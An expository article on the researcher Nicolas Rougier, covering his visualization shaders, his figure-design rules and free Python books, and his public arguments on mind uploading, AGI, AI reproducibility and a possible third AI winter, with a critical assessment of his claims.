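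Rougier timed the method on a 2013 laptop by drawing 10,000 line segments. Plain lines without smoothing took 17.8 milliseconds per frame, smooth solid lines 19.7 and dotted lines 37.2. The method also needs up to six times as much memory as plain lines. Semi-transparent lines show flaws at sharp corners, where segments overlap, and the ends of thick dashes wrongly bend with a curve. In *Antialiased 2D Grid, Marker, and Arrow Shaders* (2014), Rougier applied shaders to other parts of a graph, including the curved grids of map projections.

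### Figures that mislead

*Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* appeared in PLoS Computational Biology in September 2014 and had half a million views by September 2020. Rougier's co-authors were Michael Droettboom of the Space Telescope Science Institute and Philip Bourne of the US National Institutes of Health.

One rule is not to mislead the reader, which is easy to do by accident. Rougier and colleagues show the values 30, 20, 15 and 10 as discs. If each value sets the radius, the first disc has nine times the area of the last, although its value is only three times as large. The correct version makes the area proportional to the value, so the first disc is √3, or about 1.7, times as wide as the last. Rougier and colleagues say the mistake is very common in the literature because plotting commands often use the radius by default.

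Their other example is a bar chart of ten values on an axis that runs from 80 to 100. The bars look very different, but on an axis from 0 to 100 they look nearly the same. A bar for 95 should be about 6% taller than a bar for 90, but if the axis starts at 80 it is 50% taller. Rougier and colleagues argue that labelling the axis does not fix this, because readers notice the bars most.

They recommend showing the full range of values "when relevant", and not every graph needs it. A bar should start at zero because its length represents its value. But starting a line graph of a patient's temperature at zero would make a fever hard to see.

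Software often makes these choices automatically, so another rule is not to trust the defaults. The designers of a plotting library choose settings that work tolerably for any graph but are rarely the best for a particular one. For example, Rougier and colleagues draw one signal in three color schemes, and a rainbow scheme hides fine detail that shades of a single color show. They advise using shades of one color for quantities that run from low to high, and two contrasting colors for values above and below a midpoint.

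Rougier and colleagues support the rules with examples but did not test them on readers. Some rules need no such test, since simple geometry shows what is wrong with the discs. Others depend more on judgment, such as the advice to avoid "chartjunk", the statistician Edward Tufte's word for needless decoration. Rougier and colleagues accept that an element that clutters one figure may be useful in another.

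Rougier and his co-authors made all the figures in "Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures" with Matplotlib and published the scripts, which Rougier also archived in November 2015 as *ten-rules*. They do not give reproducibility as a reason. Anyone with the scripts can check where an axis starts or redraw a figure with different settings. But several figures use approximate or invented data, so rerunning their scripts reproduces the picture without checking a scientific result.

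### Three free books

In *From Python to Numpy*, Rougier (2017) teaches readers to replace loops with operations on whole arrays, known as vectorization. One example in the chapter *Code vectorization* is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

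A program in ordinary Python goes through the grid row by row and cell by cell, adding up the neighbours of each. The NumPy version adds shifted copies of the whole grid. In one dimension, take the row Z = 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, where the zeros at the ends are a permanent border. Leaving off the last two numbers gives the left neighbours of the three inner cells, and leaving off the first two gives their right neighbours:

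| | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left neighbours, Z[:-2] | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right neighbours, Z[2:] | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the full game, adding together eight shifted copies of the grid, one for each direction including the diagonals, counts the neighbours of every cell. Two more whole-grid operations then find the cells that survive and the cells that come to life. The computer still goes through the cells one by one, but in NumPy's compiled code, which is much faster than having Python interpret every step.

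Simple array operations can also do unnecessary work. To draw the Mandelbrot set, a program repeats a calculation for each point until the result exceeds a limit. A loop can stop as soon as a point passes the limit, but the simplest array version keeps testing every point until the last round. In Rougier's benchmark, the loop took 6.1 seconds and this array version took 1.15 seconds. A version that drops the finished points from the array took 0.51 seconds but needs longer code.

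*Python & OpenGL for Scientific Visualization* explains shaders and then how to draw things such as contour lines and markers. Rougier released it in May 2018, describing it as "unfinished", and last updated it that October. For simplicity, he uses a version of OpenGL with 142 functions, compared with 653 in the full version 4.5. The examples were written for Python 3.6 and rely on Glumpy, so some may need changes to run on a current computer.

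*Scientific Visualization: Python & Matplotlib* begins with the parts of a figure and how to design one, then covers 3D graphics, animation and speed, and ends with worked examples.

Rougier's résumé lists *From Python to Numpy* under 2016 and the Matplotlib book under 2020, but elsewhere he gives 2017 and 2021. The later years match the finished editions. The NumPy book's title page has a 2017 copyright and lists May 2017 as the latest version, and LaLIST's *Scientific Visualization*, a French catalogue entry, dates the Matplotlib book to 2021. That book's files had been on GitHub since August 2019, so "2020" may refer to a draft.

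All three books are free to read online, and Rougier also publishes their source files. The licence of the OpenGL book lets anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes, as long as they credit Rougier and share the result on the same terms. Its code has a BSD licence, which also permits commercial use. Rougier writes that "knowledge should be free" and invites readers who can afford it to give €5 or €10 towards conference travel and further books. He would accept a publisher only if every version stayed free online. A printed edition of the Matplotlib book costs $49. Rougier has a permanent post at Inria, so he doesn't depend on the books for a living.

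Rougier has also made shorter teaching materials, including *100 Numpy Exercises* and Matplotlib's official cheat sheets. NumFOCUS, a charity that supports open-source scientific software, helped pay for the cheat sheets in 2020.

### How many people use them

GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show they like it. The Matplotlib book had about 11,700 stars on October 28, 2026, according to Star History's *rougier/scientific-visualization-book*. In January 2024, the latest date for which Rougier gives figures, the NumPy exercises had about 11,000 and the cheat sheets 7,100.

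A star doesn't show that anyone has read the book or run the code, and people have little reason to remove one when they stop using a project. Glumpy had 1,269 stars in March 2026, but Ecosyste.ms counted only 704 downloads in a month. VisPy had fewer than three times as many stars, 3,471 in 2025, but Anaconda alone had recorded a total of 1.1 million downloads by May 2026. Download counts can overstate use, because automated systems can install the same package repeatedly.

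People also use Rougier's work in ways that neither measure captures. A Stanford course website hosts a copy of his Game of Life program, *From Numpy to Python* (Rougier, 2017). Matplotlib's developers list his book and *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* among their *External resources* for users.

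## Public arguments about artificial intelligence

Rougier was writing and speaking about AI for the general public well before ChatGPT. His 2015 résumé entries include *L'intelligence artificielle n'aura pas lieu* ("Artificial intelligence will not happen") and a talk on whether people should be afraid of AI. In December 2023, he and Silène Edgar started a writing workshop for scientists, which led to the book *IA Logs* (2024). Hypermondes, a science fiction association of which Rougier is vice-head, published the book.

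### Uploading a mind

In 2013 the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that in just over 30 years people would upload their minds to computers and become digitally immortal. Rougier replied in 2015 with two articles for the French edition of The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. English versions followed in 2016.

Rougier (2016) begins *Silicon soul* with the body. Most of the brain processes information from the senses, so an uploaded brain would have to get this information from somewhere. He cites experiments by Donald Hebb, the psychologist behind the learning rule in the dual competition model. Hebb paid students to lie still around the clock while glasses, gloves and helmets blocked most of their senses. Most gave up after two or three days because they could no longer think coherently and had begun to hallucinate.

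An uploaded brain would therefore need an artificial body to stay sane. Rougier thinks cameras and motors would make a poor one. A human eye has about 5 million cones and 100 million rods, and further layers of cells process the signal before it reaches the brain. The body also solves some problems by itself. Soft, sensitive fingertips let us pick up a small object without the brain working out an exact grip, and picking it up is much harder with a thimble on each finger. Rougier concludes that a mind in a different body would experience the world differently and so would change.

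Hebb's experiments are good evidence that a brain needs input, but a simulated body in a simulated world might provide it. People who go blind or lose a hand experience the world differently, and we don't say that their minds have gone. The argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a mind could be moved unchanged than against uploading altogether.

The companion article in The Conversation, *Why you'll never be able to upload your brain to the cloud*, is about how much data a copy of a brain would require. Rougier counts 86 billion neurons, each in contact with 10,000 others on average, which makes 860 trillion connections. The article gives 860 billion, an error corrected on his homepage at LaBRI. He estimates that a copy might need thousands or even millions of pieces of information for each neuron. He puts the total in the "zetta" range, around 10²¹, and writes that computers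 could not yet handle that much as a whole.

The multiplication gives a much smaller number:

| What the copy records | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 values per neuron | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 10³ | 8.6 × 10¹³ (86 tera) |
| 1 million values per neuron | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁶ | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ (86 peta) |
| 1 million values per connection | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁶ | 8.6 × 10²⁰ (0.86 zetta) |

Coming close to Rougier's total would require a million values for every *connection*. BrainFacts' *Heads in the Cloud* separately estimates a minimum of 1.8 × 10¹⁸, assuming 89 billion neurons, 10,000 contacts each and about 2,000 proteins per contact. At one byte per value, 86 peta values would take up 86 petabytes, which large data centers can already store, so storage is not the obstacle on Rougier's figures.

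His better argument is that nobody knows which details of a brain make someone the person they are. The shape of each neuron's branches may matter, or the positions of its ion pumps, or the state of its chemical messengers. A scan that missed a detail that matters would fail however much data it stored. Brain mapping has not settled this. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* (2025) describes a complete map of a fly's brain and maps of tiny portions of a mouse's, and suggests that a complete human map may be possible in a few decades.

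Despite the "never" in the headline, Rougier ends by saying that no one knows whether uploading a brain will ever be possible. He claims only that the idea makes no sense in the current state of science. He does not think progress in AI brings uploading closer, because he sees AI as related to neuroscience in the way aeronautics is related to ornithology. Engineers stopped copying birds long ago, and he compares uploading a brain because AI has improved to gluing feathers to an airplane and calling it a bird.

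### What a cat can do

The airplane comparison also suggests that a machine could become very capable without resembling a brain. But in his best-known article on AI, published in The Conversation in 2019, Rougier uses a cat to show what machines lack. The title calls the reader's cat bad at chess but "way smarter than even the most advanced AI". A cat can walk, jump, hunt, play, learn, be afraid and raise kittens, and it has learned to get its owner to open a door. Rougier wrote that engineers were beginning to reproduce only a handful of these abilities. Building a robot that walked more or less properly on two legs had taken decades of research.

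Rougier's argument also covers image recognition. In supervised learning, programmers show a program many labelled images, perhaps a million of cats, until it can label new ones. Rougier says the program calculates "a kind of average" of the images. That is too simple, since these programs learn whichever features best separate one label from another, and an average of a million cat images would be a blur. But his main point is still right. The program has only pixels and a label, while people also know a cat by its purr, the feel of its fur and the smell of its litter box.

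The symbol grounding problem, as philosophers call it, is the question of how a symbol comes to mean something in the world. Rougier argues that the learner needs a body. He borrows a slogan from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, "elephants don't play chess", and illustrates the problem with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. Her teacher spelled words into her palm for a long time without success. Keller finally understood when her teacher did this while water from a well ran over her other hand.

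Keller's story supports Rougier up to a point, because the signs meant nothing to her until she connected them with a sensation. But her story also shows how much a person can learn about the world without sight or hearing, so even if understanding requires some contact with the world, it may not require much.

Rougier had given a funnier example in a 2015 talk, *Une brève histoire de l'intelligence artificielle*. He showed a conversation with a chatbot called Alice in which the human typed nothing but "Hodor", the only word a character in *Game of Thrones* ever says. Alice asked about life in Hodor, as if it were a town, and later remarked that Hodor was a pretty color. Current chatbots would recognize the character, but better answers alone do not settle the question the cat article raises, which is whether they understand the joke.

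Robots offer a more direct test. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a study of general-purpose language models. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

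The second result is harder to reconcile with Rougier's view. The language model succeeded more often than not when it was given a body, but it should have failed almost every time if a system has to learn concepts through a body of its own. If grounding means being able to connect words with objects and actions, it is no longer "completely unresolved", as he called it in 2019.

Rougier could reply that ten tasks in a simulator cover little of what a cat does in a day, and that somebody else chose the tasks, whereas a cat pursues its own goals. This reply extends his argument, but he has not published it. It is fair, though future robots could prove it wrong. The 2019 article also makes a stronger claim that they could not disprove. Rougier asks whether an algorithm could understand a drink if it is never thirsty, or fire if it has never been burned. If understanding requires *feeling* thirst,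 a robot's success rate in a factory or a simulator is not evidence either way. But then a machine could lack understanding in this sense and still do most of what people do.

### AGI and the companies that promise it

The cat article concludes that there will be no general AI until researchers solve the grounding problem, and that solving it would probably not be enough. General AI, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at a human level, though definitions vary. In the 2015 talk, Rougier had already questioned the "singularity", the supposed moment when computers become more intelligent than humans, by asking which intelligence people meant. That question also applies to the claim that a cat is "way smarter" than an AI that beats it at chess.

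More recently Rougier has spoken publicly about AGI and the companies that promise it. In 2024 he gave the satirical weekly Charlie Hebdo an interview titled *Il faut se méfier des discours colportés par les géants de l'IA* ("We should be wary of the claims spread by the AI giants"). In 2025 he discussed the future of AI with the environmental news site Reporterre, and spoke to the newspaper Le Parisien about general intelligence and the abilities of language models. That October he and D. Pucheu gave a talk in Bordeaux on the "myth and limits" of AGI, the day after one on AI's hidden costs.

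Companies that sell AI have reasons to exaggerate, but some of their claims can be checked without trusting them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

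Three days before the proof appeared, the research group Epoch AI published less favorable results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

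The gap between models' benchmark scores and their performance on real work is good support for Rougier's wariness, since companies advertise their models with those scores. It is also evidence against the claim that AGI has already arrived. It is much weaker evidence that AGI is a myth, if that means it will never exist, because Epoch tested only models from one autumn.

The proof is harder to reconcile with Rougier's view. He could answer that mathematics, like chess, deals only in symbols and exact rules, so a program needs no body and a computer can check each step. He does not make this argument himself, but it follows naturally from the cat article. It would explain why AI is doing so well in mathematics and less well in the open-ended tasks that Epoch set. But in 2026, tasks of this kind include some of the hardest intellectual work people do. An AI confined to them would fall short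 of general intelligence and still change a great deal.

Rougier's statements on whether AI could destroy humanity are brief, and his view of that risk cannot be inferred from his doubts about AGI. In 2015 he said that a Terminator would not be possible right away, and perhaps not at all, and added, "But there are already drones." The introduction to a video by Rougier in *Demystify artificial intelligence* mentions warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and says that the question of Terminator destroying humanity "does not arise like that". Both statements concern a film's version of the danger and predate current AI. In September 2024 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, interviewed him about AI safety and neurotechnology.

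Rougier's remark about drones relates to his concern about surveillance, which does not require AGI. He belongs to the Observatoire de la surveillance en démocratie, a group of researchers from law, computer science, history and other fields who study how states and companies monitor people. He spoke about AI and surveillance at a workshop in April 2025. In October he gave Charlie Hebdo another interview, about a contract between the US immigration agency ICE and Zignal, whose software analyzes social media posts. The following month Mélanie Romano began a doctorate on surveillance technologies under Rougier and Pauline Gervier.

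### Can other researchers check the results?

Rougier also brought his work on reproducibility to AI research. In February 2018 he told Matthew Hutson, for the Science news article *Artificial intelligence faces a replication crisis*, that outsiders might assume reproducibility was more or less guaranteed in AI because researchers have the code. "Far from it," he said. Hutson also reported Odd Erik Gundersen's survey of 400 algorithms from papers at two leading AI conferences, which found that only 6% of the presenters had shared their code and about a third had shared their test data. That summer Rougier presented ReScience at a workshop on reproducibility at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

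Gundersen and three colleagues measured the problem again in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies but had to drop eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware. Of the other 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies with shared code and data, compared with 33% of those with only shared data. The quality of the code's documentation made no clear difference.

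These percentages are rough because they come from only 22 studies, and researchers who share their code may also be more careful in other ways. Still, the results support Rougier's 2018 remark and his long campaign for publishing code. The eight abandoned studies point to a problem that publishing code does not solve, since few universities can afford to retrain the largest models.

On May 18, 2024, Rougier wrote on his news page at LaBRI that he had signed "the letter asking for more transparency to Nature". This was almost certainly the open letter protesting the journal's decision to publish an article on AlphaFold 3 without the code. AlphaFold 3 is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. Nature had published the article on May 8, and DeepMind released the code for academic use that November.

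In 2025 Rougier helped organize a workshop on AI and scientific integrity, and spoke at Inria about AI's effect on scientific publishing.

The Riemann proof suggests that what needs to be reproducible depends on the claim. Anyone with enough computing power can check the proof, even though nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the search that led to it. A claim that one model reasons better than another comes with no proof to check, so other researchers need the model, the test questions and the settings.

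### A third AI winter?

Tolerance.ca's *L’histoire de l’IA, faite de cycles entre attentes démesurées et réelles avancées* (2026) ("The history of AI, made of cycles between excessive expectations and real advances") links to Rougier's latest article on AI, which The Conversation's French edition published on August 19, 2026. Rougier writes that AI is receiving unprecedented media attention and huge investment while the economic returns are slow to appear, and that many experts fear a financial bubble. He argues that this tension is not new and is central to the field's history. A summary in IMN's *Nicolas Rougier dans The Conversation* (2026) raises the question of whether a third AI winter is coming.

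An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall after inflated expectations. In his 2015 talk, Rougier blamed the first winter on the limits of logic and of contemporary computers. Researchers lost their funding when they failed to produce what they had promised, including general intelligence. Interest revived in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. But according to Inria Learning Lab's *A brief history of AI*, progress was again slower than funders had hoped, and a second winter lasted about ten years.

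Investors did lose some of their enthusiasm in the months after Rougier's article. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Later in November the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion in bonds in 2026.

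This fits Rougier's worry about a bubble, but the two earlier AI winters began when technical progress disappointed people and funders then withdrew. In autumn 2026, share prices fell in the same weeks that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, returns, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. None of these worries is evidence that the technology has stopped improving. The dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many internet companies, but internet use kept growing every year.

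The best case for a third AI winter is that a loss of funding could slow research, rather than the reverse, though this goes beyond what Rougier has argued. Training and running large models takes huge data centers, and companies now borrow heavily to build them. If lenders pulled back, progress could slow even though the methods still worked. Researchers in the 1970s needed far less equipment, so a loss of investor confidence may matter more today than it did then.

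It is also unclear which technologies an AI winter would affect. The linguist Emily Bender objects to treating AI as a single thing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the name was a marketing term from its first use, in the funding proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and that it still covers unrelated technologies such as chess programs, machine translation and the prediction of protein shapes. Spending on chatbots could collapse while work on proteins continued.

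Two past AI winters are a weak basis for predicting a third, and Rougier only asks whether one is coming. By early December 2026, share prices had fallen but investment had not, at least in the American figures. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, published on November 25, Axios reported that the government had raised its estimate of growth partly because companies were spending so much on AI. Those figures cover July to September, before the worst of the sell-off.
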